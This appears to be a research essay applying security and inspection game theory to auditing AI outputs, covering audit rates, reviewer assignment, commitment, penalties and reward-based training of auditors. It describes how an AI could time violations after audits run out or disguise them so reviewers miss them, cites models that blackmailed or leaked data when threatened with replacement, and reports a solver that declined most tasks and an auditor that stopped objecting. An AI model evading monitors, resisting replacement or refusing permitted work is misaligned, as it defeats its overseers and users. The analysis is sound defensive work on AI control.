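The floor does almost nothing to stop an attacker, because a violation placed in an email would escape these audits 99 times in 100. But the audits do give the team decent evidence about how often the system makes ordinary mistakes. After 20 days the team has audited 100 emails, and if 3% of emails contain a fault, it has about a 95% chance of having seen at least one. A rare violation that somebody placed deliberately would probably still escape, so finding no violations in these audits is only weak evidence that there is no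 attacker.

### From audit rates to a list of outputs

The team still has to turn a rate of 63.6% into a list of merges to audit. One way is to decide independently for each output, as if tossing a weighted coin. This gives an average of 100 audits a day, with a standard deviation of about 7.5, and the number would exceed the budget on nearly half of all days. If reviewers skip the surplus audits, the real rates will be lower than planned. If they skip whatever looks dullest, an attacker may be able to predict which outputs they will skip.

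When the outputs arrive in one batch, shuffling each class avoids the problem. The team shuffles the 100 merges and audits the first 64, then shuffles the 400 analyses and audits the first 36, which makes exactly 100 audits every day. The rounding does almost no harm, because a merge is now worth 3.60 to the attacker and an analysis 3.64.

If every output has its own rate, the team can use systematic sampling, a method from survey statistics. For example, the team might have two audits for four outputs, A, B, C and D, with rates of 90%, 50%, 40% and 20%. It lays the outputs end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its rate, so the line is 2 units long. It then chooses a random point in the first unit, adds a second point one unit further along, and audits the two outputs on which the points fall. If the first point is at 0.3, it falls on A, and the second, at 1.3, falls on B.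 If the first is at 0.5, the second is at 1.5, and the team audits A and C. The method always selects exactly two outputs, and each output has its intended chance of being selected.

Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that in the basic game, if each rate is between 0 and 1 and the rates add up to no more than the number of audits, some lottery over complete selections produces exactly those rates. There are usually many such lotteries, and they differ in which audits they combine. In the example just given, B and C never appear together, so if the AI could find out that one of them was due for an audit, it would know that the other was not. Shuffling the order of the line before each draw weakens such patterns.

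When an audit has to happen before an action takes effect, the team must decide at random whether to audit each action as it arrives. The number of audits then varies from day to day, so the team needs to keep some time in reserve. If it sets the rates as though it had only 85 audits a day, it will exceed 100 audits on about one day in a hundred, and the worst-case harm rises only to 3.77.

### Reviewers with different skills

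So far any reviewer could audit any output. Suppose instead that software engineers do 50 of the 100 daily audits and data analysts do the other 50, and that only the engineers can judge a code merge. The team can now audit at most half of the merges, so a merge is worth at least 5 to the attacker, while even an unaudited analysis is worth only 4. The analysts' audits therefore don't reduce the worst-case harm, which would still be 5 without them. Training some analysts to review merges would help far more than hiring more analysts, because each extra merge audit lowers the harm by 0.1 until the team audits 60 merges a day.

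Different skills also make the draw harder. Imagine two reviewers for the three changes in the coding example. The first can audit the login code or the feature, and the second can audit the feature or the documentation. The plan is as follows:

| | Login code | Feature | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second reviewer | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Total | 70% | 80% | 50% |

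If each reviewer draws separately, both will choose the feature on 15% of days, and one of the two audits will be wasted. The feature then gets an audit on only 65% of days instead of the planned 80%. To get the planned rates, the team has to make a single draw that assigns both reviewers and never gives them the same item. On 50% of days, the first reviewer takes the login code and the second takes the feature. On 20% of days, they take the login code and the documentation, and on the remaining 30%, the feature and the documentation.

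Korzhyk and colleagues show that such a lottery always exists when each review covers one target. They use the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which applies to tables of numbers between 0 and 1. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones. Here each row is a reviewer, each column is a change, and each table of zeros and ones is one day's assignment. The number of assignments in the lottery grows at most with the square of the combined number of reviewers and targets, and a computer can find them quickly.

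*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) includes restrictions on auditors in the optimization. It considers organizations such as hospitals, where auditors look for employees who open or disclose confidential records. An auditor may lack the expertise or authority to check some cases, and a manager may be responsible only for the people who report to her.

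The straightforward program has an unknown for every pair of auditor and target. Blocki and colleagues replace these with one audit rate per target and add limits on the rates. For any group of auditors, the rates of the targets that only members of the group can audit can't add up to more than the number of auditors in the group, counting each auditor as one audit. In the running example, the limit for the engineers is that the rates for the 100 merges can add up to at most 50.

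In the worst case, the number of these limits grows exponentially with the number of auditors. Blocki and colleagues show that the number stays manageable if there are only a few types of target, or if auditors' responsibilities overlap in a simple enough way. A team that sorts AI outputs into a few classes, with the same reviewers qualified for everything in a class, would meet the first condition.

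Their model also lets the defender choose how severely to punish a violation, which makes the problem nonlinear. So they try many levels of punishment, solve a set of linear programs for each, and keep the best result. When the list of limits is short enough, they also have an approximation method that is guaranteed to get as close to the best policy as the user wants, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy.

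In experiments with randomly generated payoffs, replacing the unknowns made the calculation up to three times faster for audit games, which include the choice of punishment. With 200 targets and 100 auditors, the average time fell from 234 minutes to 81. For security games, which have no punishment to choose, Blocki and colleagues report that the calculation became more than 100 times faster. The time fell from about 8,500 minutes to 28 with 3,000 targets and 500 auditors, and from about 110,000 minutes (eleven weeks) to 119 with 5,000 targets and 1,000 auditors.

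The two long times are extrapolations from 12-hour runs, so the largest speed-ups are estimates. Blocki and colleagues also divided the auditors into groups with separate targets, which suits their method well. ORIGAMI handles far more targets, but it does not account for who can audit what, so the rates it produces may be impossible to carry out. Blocki and colleagues leave combining the two approaches to future work.

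### Which constraints make the problem hard

The best audit policy can become hard to compute when one review covers several targets. Restrictions on who can audit what don't cause this difficulty by themselves. Researchers on security games call a set of targets covered together a schedule. The standard example is an air marshal's outbound flight and the return flight the marshal then has to take. For AI outputs, a schedule could be a session, since a reviewer who opens a transcript sees every action in it.

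Suppose two agents each produce one output for each of two projects, which makes four outputs. One reviewer audits everything by one agent, and the other audits everything in one project. If both choose at random, each reviewer has a 50% chance of auditing any given output. A linear program that adds these chances together would give every output a 100% chance of being audited. But whichever agent and project the reviewers choose, they overlap on one output, so they cover only three of the four. The true audit rate is 75%, and an attacker gets through a quarter of the time. This example has the same structure as a counterexample in Korzhyk and colleagues' paper.

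In many cases, there is probably no efficient program that would fix this. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which cases are easy and which are NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the instance, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| Targets covered by one review | Interchangeable reviewers | Reviewers with different abilities |
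|---|---|---|
| One | Efficient | Efficient |
| Up to two | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Three or more | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hardness results hold even when the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. In the proof for schedules of three outputs, the difficulty comes from fitting schedules together without overlap. If there are 300 outputs and 100 reviewers, and each reviewer audits one schedule from a permitted list, the defender can prevent all harm only if some choice of 100 schedules covers every output exactly once. Deciding whether such a choice exists is a known NP-hard problem, and a fast method for finding the best audit policy would solve it quickly too.

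The bundles have to overlap for this to happen. If each output belongs to exactly one session, and all sessions take equally long to review, the auditor can treat a session as a single target, worth as much to the attacker as the most valuable output in it. *GUARD* (2025), which constructs realistic security games for testing algorithms, uses the same simplification in a proof. With sessions as targets, ORIGAMI works as before, so a company that can choose how to bundle outputs for its reviewers has a good reason to avoid overlap.

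Quotas, such as a limit of ten audited outputs per project, can cause a similar problem. *Additive Security Games* (2022) notes that existing methods can return audit rates that no lottery can produce, and cites a condition from Eric Budish and colleagues that rules this out. Roughly, the limits must divide into two groups, and any two limits in the same group must cover either separate sets of audits or sets where one contains the other. Limits per reviewer and per project meet this condition, but adding limits per agent that cut across both may break it.

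NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real problems are sometimes easier. Kiekintveld and colleagues found that simple heuristics could produce joint assignments for air marshals that came close to the calculated rates. But exact methods still run into limits in practice. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that the best exact solver for air marshals handled up to 200 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States on an average day. A solver for screening airport passengers handled 110 flights an hour, half the number that can leave Atlanta. The paper therefore looks for approximate solutions.

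For auditing AI outputs, an approximate solution is usually good enough. Blocki and colleagues point out that the inputs to these games are never known with certainty, so a very precise answer has little value. In the running example, a policy 1% worse than the best would add about 0.04 to the worst-case harm, while underestimating the harm from an email added 0.45.

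## Why should the auditor commit to a policy in advance?

In the examples so far, the reviewer set the audit rates first and kept to them while the attacker responded. If the reviewer instead decides case by case whether an audit seems worthwhile, the game is different and the reviewer often does worse.

Inspection games show the difference in its simplest form. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces them to arms control problems in the 1960s and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. An inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other player chooses whether to break the rules or comply, unlike the attacker in the earlier examples, who always struck somewhere.

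### One output, without commitment

This example uses a single AI output and, again, invented payoffs. The AI gains 1 from a violation that nobody audits, loses 4 if an audit catches it, and gets 0 for complying. An audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and always catches a violation in time to prevent harm. The auditor loses 20 if it misses a violation. The table lists the auditor's payoff first.

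| | AI complies | AI violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor audits | −1, 0 | −1, −4 |
| Auditor doesn't audit | 0, 0 | −20, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices by the auditor and the AI is stable. If the AI always complied, the auditor would save money by never auditing. The AI would then do better by violating, the auditor would start auditing, and the AI would go back to complying. In the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, both randomize. Each must leave the other indifferent between its two options, because a player that preferred one would always choose it.

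If *p* is the audit rate, the AI's expected payoff from a violation is (1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.2. If *q* is the probability of a violation, the auditor loses 20*q* on average by skipping the audit and 1 by doing it. These losses are equal at *q* = 0.05.

Over 1,000 such outputs, the auditor does about 200 audits and the AI commits about 50 violations. The audits catch 10 violations, and the other 40 do 800 units of harm. Adding 200 units for the audits gives a total loss of 1,000, or 1 per output, which is the same as the loss from auditing everything.

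### What commitment adds

Now suppose the auditor commits to auditing 21% of outputs, and the AI responds to that rate. A violation is worth −0.05 to the AI, so it complies. The auditor's only loss is from the audits themselves, 0.21 per output. Over 1,000 outputs, the auditor does ten more audits than before, and its total loss falls from 1,000 to 210.

At an audit rate of exactly 20%, the AI is indifferent between complying and not complying. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium it complies, which lowers the loss to 0.2. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves that in any two-by-two game with the same circular preferences, the inspector's best commitment is to the equilibrium inspection rate, provided that the inspector prefers compliance at that rate. The inspected party then complies, and the inspector is strictly better off than without commitment. The inspected party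 does no worse (the AI's expected payoff is 0 either way). Von Stengel credits the original observation to Michael Maschler (1966).

Commitment can help the auditor even when no single audit is worth its cost. Suppose an audit costs 25 instead of 1. Without commitment, the auditor wouldn't audit even an output certain to contain a violation, because the violation's harm is only 20. The AI would therefore violate every time, and the auditor would lose 20 per output. Committing to audit one output in five would deter the violations at an average cost of 5 per output.

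*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that in every finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, if the follower observes the commitment, best responds and breaks ties in the leader's favour. This is because the leader can always commit to its own part of a Nash equilibrium, and the follower's part is then still a best response.

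The auditor has to commit to probabilities, because a fixed rule let the attacker in the coding example avoid the login audits. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in games with certain kinds of ties, a best commitment without randomness is already part of a Nash equilibrium. So where commitment beats every Nash equilibrium, the best commitment is random. The AI also has to respond to the audit rate, either because it knows the policy or because training has shaped its behaviour, as in the solver and auditor of Agarwal and colleagues.

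The result guarantees only that the defender does at least as well by committing, and sometimes there is no gain. In the example with 1,000 outputs a day, the attacker always attacked and gained exactly what the defender lost. The worst-case harm in that game is 3.64 with or without commitment, because the two sides have no common interest that the defender could exploit by committing. In the inspection game they do share an interest, since both prefer compliance to a caught violation.

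### The paradox of penalties

Without commitment, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations. In equilibrium, the AI violates at the rate that makes the auditor indifferent between auditing and not auditing, which is the cost of an audit divided by the harm from a missed violation. A heavier penalty instead lowers the audit rate, which is 1/(1 + penalty) when the gain from a violation is 1.

| Penalty | Audit rate in both cases | Violation rate without commitment | Auditor's loss without commitment | Auditor's loss with commitment |
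|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20% | 5% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |

Without commitment, the auditor responds to a heavier penalty by auditing less, until violating is as tempting as before. Raising the penalty from 4 to 9 increases missed violations from 40 to 45 per 1,000 outputs, and the extra harm exactly cancels the benefit of doing fewer audits. With commitment, violations stay at zero, and a heavier penalty reduces the number of audits needed to keep them there.

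Changing the auditor's own incentives has the opposite effect. Without commitment, if audits cost half as much or missed violations do twice the harm, the audit rate stays at 20% and the violation rate falls to 2.5%.

People don't follow this logic reliably. In a laboratory experiment, Rauhut (2009), *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that inspectors inspected less when punishments were heavier, as predicted. But Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), *Opening the Black Box*, found the reverse in an experiment with 675 people in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, saw how large the sanction would be and then paid for a probability of detection between 25% and 85%. Enforcers chose higher probabilities for heavier sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but its size made no difference when a computer had drawn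 it at random.

The experiment differed somewhat from the inspection game. The enforcers paid for monitoring, while the charity bore the loss from a theft. The enforcers also played only once, so they could not learn that a heavy sanction would let them monitor less. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that auditors will automatically audit less when penalties rise.

The result about the potential takers may be more useful to an auditor. They saw the sanction but not the detection probability, and on average they expected about the same chance of detection at every level of sanction. If an AI's designers want a high audit rate to deter anybody, such as a malicious user, they probably have to make the rate itself visible, because people won't infer it from a severe penalty.

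### Keeping the promise when nothing turns up

A commitment that works soon looks like a waste of money, because once the AI complies, each skipped audit saves 1 and causes no immediate loss. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the problem, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. A manager who sees 200 clean audits a month may reasonably ask why the company still pays for them, and can't tell from clean records whether the audits are deterring anything. But if the manager cuts the audits and the AI learns of it, the two are back in the game without commitment.

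The usual first step in committing to a policy is to publish it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies inspections in which the inspector announces the procedures beforehand, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the other side then complies. But publication alone is a weak commitment. A company can announce a 20% audit rate and quietly audit only 5% of outputs, with no consequences unless somebody can count the audits.

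Automated selection makes the promise harder to break by accident. In von Stengel's version of inspector leadership, the inspector uses a "roulette wheel" with a verifiable probability to decide whether to inspect. For AI outputs, a program could draw the sample and hold each selected output until a reviewer files a result. Skipping an audit would then take a deliberate act that leaves a record. Somebody can still change the program's settings, so it helps to require either a second person's approval or a delay before a change takes effect.

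A fixed review budget works because skipping an audit saves very little once the company has hired its reviewers for the year and has no other work for them. Suppose an audit costs 1, of which only 0.2 can still be avoided. Then even an auditor with no other commitment will audit whenever the chance of a violation exceeds 1%, and the equilibrium violation rate falls from 5% to 1%. This effect ends when the reviewers are needed elsewhere, such as for a product launch.

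The audit budget can also run out before the last output. Suppose the auditor has one audit for every five outputs and chooses the output at random. If the AI can't see when the audit happens, each output has a 20% chance of an audit, which is just enough to deter a violation. If it can see, it can wait for the audit and violate afterwards, and 80% of the time there will be an output left. Von Stengel solves this kind of sequential game, and his formula makes a late audit more likely. With the payoffs used here, the audit falls on each of the first four outputs with probability 1/9 and on the last with probability 5/9. The AI still violates after the audit if any outputs remain, but that now happens 44% of the time instead of 80%.

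Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency, with a public randomizing device, instead of a fixed number of inspections. If every output independently has a 20% chance of being audited, the audits never run out, so the AI can't find a safe period by watching earlier ones. The workload will vary, so the team needs some spare capacity.

An outsider who sees only the audit log can fairly easily tell whether the company has quietly cut its audit rate. At a promised rate of 20%, a run of 1,000 outputs should contain about 200 audits, give or take 25, so a log with 150 would be strong evidence that the company had fallen short. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random numbers before the draw and reveal the numbers afterwards. The outsider could then work out which outputs the reviewers should have audited, although nobody outside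 the selection system knew in advance. Checking that the reviewers did more than click "approve" is harder, because the outsider would have to plant known violations and count how many the reviewers find.

The auditor should commit to a minimum audit rate and remain free to audit more. If the AI actually loses only 3 when caught, deterring it takes a 25% audit rate, and at 21% it violates every time. The auditor then loses about 16 per output, compared with 1 without any commitment. An auditor who finds violations must be able to raise the rate immediately, and the possibility of a higher rate doesn't weaken deterrence.

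### Auditing for the sake of the data

Even without committing to a policy, an auditor may keep monitoring to learn how high the current risk is. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses an inspector with this motive. In the model, the world switches at random between a high-risk and a low-risk state that nobody can observe directly. People get opportunities to break the rules only in the high-risk state, for example while a software exploit circulates before somebody patches it. Catching a violation proves that the risk is high, while monitoring without finding anything gradually lowers the inspector's estimate of the risk. If the inspector stops monitoring, they learn nothing more and their estimate drifts back to its long-run average.

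Che and colleagues compare three inspectors, none of whom can commit to a policy in advance. The first ignores past data. The second uses the data, but monitors only when the current risk seems high enough to justify it. The third also considers how monitoring now will inform later decisions.

Using the data in the short-sighted way is worthless, because the second inspector has the same long-run expected loss as the first, and violations can even be more frequent. Data would help by revealing periods when the inspector is strictly better off not monitoring. But only monitoring can show this inspector that the risk is falling, and the inspector cuts back as soon as monitoring stops being worth its immediate cost. The estimated risk therefore never gets low enough to make not monitoring strictly better. If the inspector also gets news from other sources, such as complaints or whistleblowers,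 the equivalence no longer holds, and the data can be valuable even to a short-sighted inspector.

The far-sighted inspector keeps monitoring at levels of suspicion where the other inspector would stop. When violations are neither too rare nor too common, a long quiet spell leads to partial monitoring instead of none, because the risk may have risen again unnoticed. Potential violators understand this, so they violate less often, and the inspector's expected loss is lower than under either of the other policies. Che and colleagues call the desire for information an endogenous commitment device. It also removes the paradox of penalties, since a heavier penalty does reduce violations against this inspector once violators have begun to hold back at all.

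The one-output game gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If each audit yields information worth 0.4 to the auditor, its net cost is 0.6, and the violation rate without commitment falls from 5% to 3%. In Che and colleagues' model, the rate can't fall to zero without commitment, because the inspector learns only from the presence or absence of violations, and monitoring would reveal nothing if nobody ever committed any. An inspector able to make a binding promise could deter every violation by monitoring slightly more than the deterrence threshold. Auditors of AI outputs may have a stronger motive to audit than the model allows, since their audits also uncover honest mistakes, which occur whether or not anyone is misbehaving.

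The model differs from AI auditing in two other ways. First, its violators are a large population of people who each act rarely, so none of them considers how being caught will affect later monitoring. One AI system that produces thousands of outputs could consider this. Second, the violators can't see the inspector's record of past detections. When Che and colleagues let them see it, the violators adjust to every change in the inspector's suspicion, and the far-sighted inspector does no better than the one who ignores the data. A company that relies on its own curiosity to keep audits going therefore has good reason to keep the detailed audit results from the AI, even if it publishes the minimum rate.

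## What does being caught cost an AI system?

In the inspection game, commitment deterred violations because the AI lost 4 whenever an audit caught one. The attacker in the running example, with 1,000 outputs and 100 audits a day, loses nothing by being caught. It will keep attempting violations as long as any output might escape an audit, so the team can only push violations towards less harmful outputs.

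*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds a penalty to the security game and lets the defender choose its size. The main example is again a hospital, which commits to an audit rate *p* for each target and to a penalty *x*. Compared with an ordinary security game, the attacker's expected payoff is lower by *p* × *x* and the defender's is lower by *a* × *x*, where *a* is a constant.

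The amount *a* × *x* is the defender's loss from punishing. The defender incurs it whether or not an audit catches anyone, because it represents effects such as a climate of fear, which makes even innocent employees less productive. The model can also include a dummy target, worth nothing to either side, which represents the attacker's choice to commit no violation.

### A penalty in the running example

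Suppose the attacker receives a penalty of 2 when an audit catches a violation. A violation that would do harm *v* is now worth *v* × (1 − *p*) − 2*p* to the attacker, so the audit rate that reduces this to *u* is (*v* − *u*)/(*v* + 2). With 100 audits, the attacker's best payoff falls from 3.64 to 3.33. The audit rate for merges falls from 63.6% to 55.6%, and the rate for analyses rises from 9.1% to 11.1%. The penalty reduces the value of a merge most because the team audits merges at the highest rate, so the team can move about eight audits a day from merges to analyses.

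The harm no longer equals the attacker's payoff, since the team gains nothing from the attacker's penalty. At the new rates the attacker is indifferent between the two classes, but a violation does more expected harm in a merge (4.44 units) than in an analysis (3.56 units).

Rounding the audit numbers can change which task the attacker targets. If the team audits 56 merges and 44 analyses, the attacker slightly prefers an analysis, and the expected harm is 3.56. With 55 merges and 45 analyses, the attacker prefers a merge, and the expected harm is 4.50, which is worse than with no penalty. A team that is unsure of the attacker's payoffs could keep its old policy of 64 merges and 36 analyses. The attacker would then clearly prefer an analysis, and the expected harm would be 3.64, only slightly above the best possible.

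Heavier penalties can deter violations altogether. A violation has an expected value of zero to the attacker when the audit rate is *v*/(*v* + *x*). At a penalty of about 26, these rates are near 28% for merges, 13% for analyses and 4% for emails, and together they use the same 100 audits. The next table shows the results for intermediate penalties, assuming that an attacker who is indifferent between options chooses the one that is best for the team. The last column includes a loss from punishing of 0.1 per unit of penalty.

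| Penalty | Attacker's choice | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merge or analysis | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| 2 | Analysis | 3.56 | 3.76 |
| 10 | Analysis | 3.40 | 4.40 |
| 15 | Email | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 | Email | 0.98 | 2.98 |
| 26 | No violation | 0 | 2.60 |

The harm barely changes until the penalty is nearly 15. At that point the audits can make merges and analyses less attractive targets than an almost unaudited email, and the harm drops to 1. It drops to zero when emails stop being worthwhile targets. A moderate penalty can therefore have most of the drawbacks of a heavy one and little of the benefit.

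### Calculating the penalty

The sudden drops also make the best penalty hard to find. In the last column of the table, the loss rises, falls, rises and falls again, so a search that keeps moving in whichever direction looks better may stop at a penalty that isn't the best. Blocki and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the attacker's target is fixed.

The problem is nonlinear because it multiplies two unknowns, the penalty and the audit rates. Trying penalties in small steps and solving the usual linear programs for each one works well if *a*, which sets the loss from punishing, is small. If *a* is very large, a small error in the penalty causes a large loss, and the number of steps needed can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the inputs.

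The 2013 method instead uses the fact that, under the best policy, every target other than the one attacked is either unaudited or exactly as attractive to the attacker as that one, much as in ORIGAMI. This holds when the penalty is above zero and the attacked target isn't certain to be audited. Once the algorithm sorts the targets by their value to the attacker, the line between audited and unaudited targets can fall in only a few places. For each place, the equalities give every audit rate as a function of the penalty. The penalty is then the only unknown in the formula to be maximized, and calculus reduces the problem to finding the roots of a polynomial.

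The method can get as close to the optimum as the user wants, but it solves a separate problem for each target the attacker might choose, and the time each one takes grows with the fifth power of the number of targets. This is fast enough with three classes of outputs but far too slow if each of 1,000 outputs is a separate target. The 2013 model also has only one audit to allocate. For a team with a few classes, trying a range of penalties in a spreadsheet is probably good enough.

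### Many agents and the worst equilibrium

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* instead resolves ties against the auditor. It considers a large population, such as benefit applicants, who can each claim to belong to a better-paid category than they do. The auditor commits to an audit rate for each category. If these rates allow several equilibria among the applicants, the paper assumes that they settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

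In one of the paper's examples, half the applicants are entitled to 1 and half to 2. An audit costs the auditor 1, and anyone caught falsely claiming 2 loses 4. If the audit rate is *p*, lying is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, which is less than the 1 from an honest claim when *p* is above 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, applicants entitled to 1 do equally well by lying or being honest, and if they all lie, which is the worst case, the auditor's payoff is 0.25. As in the coding example with unfavourable ties, no audit rate is exactly optimal. The paper proves that an algorithm can still get as close to the best achievable payoff as the auditor wants, in time that grows with the square of the number of categories.

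The pessimistic assumption seems to suit AI better than the favourable one. A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so a small bias in how the model acts when nearly indifferent would show up in all of them. Independent people would be more likely to make different choices.

The paper also proves that a heavier penalty never hurts the auditor. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the audit rate, which saves money and leaves everyone's incentives unchanged. Without commitment, this saving would be lost, as the paradox of penalties showed. But in this model the auditor keeps the penalties as income and never punishes an honest applicant by mistake. When an AI system loses reward, nobody receives it, and AI audits make mistakes, so Blocki and colleagues' cost of punishing is a better guide here.

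Suppose an auditor has a fixed number of audits, the three categories pay 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for falsely claiming 3 is 4.5. If the auditor can audit fewer than about 22% of the population, everyone claiming 3 is an equilibrium whatever the audit policy, because so many people make the same claim that each one's chance of an audit is too small to deter them. Something similar could happen if AI agents can choose the class their outputs fall into, for instance by splitting one change into many small ones. The team can prevent this by auditing a fixed share of the class, so that the number of audits grows with the class, as long as it can find the extra reviewers.

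### What an AI system can lose

In these models the penalty is just a number subtracted from a payoff. A hospital employee can lose money or a job, but it is less obvious what an AI system can lose.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a penalty for being caught is a lower reward in training, which can change its behaviour whether or not it reasons about rewards. This requires the audit result to arrive during training and lower the reward for the output at fault.

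The training method can erase the size of the penalty, however. Agarwal and colleagues use a common method called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards within the group. Its standard form divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose one of eight attempts contains a violation and the other seven earn equal rewards. GRPO reinforces that attempt by about 2.65 units if no audit catches the violation and discourages it by the same amount if one does, however small the gain or heavy the penalty. Training then favours compliance only if the audit rate is above 50%, so the running example's rates of 28%, 13% and 4% would fail. A team that relies on rare audits and heavy penalties has to check that its training method preserves the difference in size between penalties and gains.

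Reversing an action, such as undoing a merge or restoring a deleted file, limits the harm but does not penalize the system. It removes the gain from the violation, which the running example already assumed, and the system can try again without losing anything.

Removing an agent's permissions also limits harm, since an agent without write access can't delete a database. Removal could change the agent's behaviour if it needs that access to finish its task and training has made it sensitive to the prospect of losing it. Developers could train this sensitivity by making violations lead to lost access, a failed task and therefore a lower reward. But the loss doesn't affect the next session if that session starts with full permissions and no memory of the last one. Malicious users are easier to deter this way because they remember losing an account.

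Retraining corrects behaviour in later versions of a model, after the violation has happened. Withdrawing a model prevents further harm from it but doesn't improve its behaviour. Either could deter violations only if the system anticipates the consequence and acts to avoid it, which it could do without complying. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), which applies theories of crime and deviance to AI incidents, cites an experiment in which 16 models worked in simulated companies and some resorted to blackmail or leaked information when threatened with replacement. A simulation is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it is a good reason not to rely on the threat of withdrawal as a deterrent. The threat may also not be believable, since withdrawing a profitable model hurts the company too.

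In training, a team can set a penalty and calculate audit rates that take it into account. For a released model with fixed weights, it is safer to assume a penalty of zero until experiments show that the model responds to the threat of losing something. In the running example, assuming no penalty means auditing 63.6% of merges instead of 28%.

### Training the auditor as well

Agarwal and colleagues' auditor is a trained model too, like the solver it checks. It earns a reward for each violation it catches, pays a cost for each audit, and loses something for each false alarm. In the Nash equilibrium, the two probabilities are

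compliance rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

audit rate = (gain from violating) / (reward lost when caught).

For example, with a catch reward of 1, an audit cost of 0.1 and a false-alarm cost of 0.2, the solver complies 75% of the time. A heavier penalty for the solver doesn't change this figure, a result known as the paradox of penalties. To raise compliance, the designer must change the auditor's rewards.

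The penalty has less effect when the judge of the audited answers makes mistakes. In an extension of the model, its effect depends on the chance that the judge condemns a violation minus the chance that the judge condemns a compliant answer. If the judge condemns 80% of violations and 10% of compliant answers, the penalty has to be about 1.4 times as heavy as with a perfect judge.

The designer wants the solver to always comply and the auditor to never have to audit, but as in the inspection game, this isn't an equilibrium. The equilibrium with the two probabilities above isn't generally stable, so models that learn in small steps may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to keep the solver and auditor close to the outcome the designer wants.

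They tested this on programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model, as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines the task. The auditor either accepts the program or writes one test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller scores the pair on tasks kept out of training: 1 for a correct program that the auditor accepts, 0.5 for a bug that it catches, 0.1 when the solver declines, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a bug that the auditor misses.

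The controller then picks the next round's rewards from eight prepared sets. It uses Thompson sampling, which usually picks the set with the best record but adds more randomness for sets it has tried less. The controller gives recent rounds more weight because the same rewards may work differently as the models change.

The comparison covers 80 rounds. "Hallucination" here means submitting a wrong program, as a share of all attempts, including those where the solver declined.

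| Training | Hallucination rate on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Both models, adaptive rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best alternative. On 400 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the rate was 84% with fixed right-or-wrong rewards and 56.75% with adaptive rewards, a 32% reduction.

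Most of the improvement seems to come from declining hard tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt everything, it failed 58% of the held-out tasks and 85% of the LiveCodeBench tasks, close to the original model's hallucination rates. The solver chose well when to decline, since it got 86% of the held-out tasks it would have declined wrong when forced to answer them. But on LiveCodeBench it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks than the model with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, and it also scored lower than that model on the designer's own scale.

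This kind of caution resembles the effect of punishment in the hospital, where innocent employees also become less productive. In a separate test, a solver trained alone received a reward of 0.1 for declining a task and nothing for a wrong answer. After training, it declined 97.5% of the held-out tasks and all 400 from LiveCodeBench.

In the run with fixed default rewards, the auditor received no penalty for missing a bug by declining to object, but a penalty of 2 for a malformed test. By the 46th round it was declining to object 99.7% of the time, and bugs went through unnoticed. A team that trains an automated auditor therefore has to penalize it for failing to object to bugs too, which requires somebody to check a sample of the outputs it accepts.

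Each result comes from a single training run. None of the alternatives switched rewards at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the controller's choices from the effect of switching itself. A random-switching comparison is more important because the controller rated all eight sets of rewards almost equally at the end of training. The violations were also ordinary bugs, not attempts to deceive an auditor.

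### Could penalties teach concealment?

Training penalizes only the violations that audits catch. A violation that reviewers fail to recognize keeps its reward, so training favours whatever made it hard to recognize.

Suppose an AI system gains 1 from a violation, the audit rate is 20% and the penalty for being caught is 10. An obvious violation has an expected penalty of 2, so training discourages it. If reviewers recognize a disguised version only 30% of the time, its expected penalty is 0.6, and training favours it over compliance. Doubling the penalty raises this to 1.2, so training discourages the disguised version too. But a better disguise, which reviewers recognize 10% of the time, would have an expected penalty of only 0.4 even after the doubling. Heavier penalties therefore discourage the violations that reviewers recognize more easily but can leave the ones they usually miss. Those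 remain only if the system comes across a good disguise during training, which is more likely for a capable system and a long training run.

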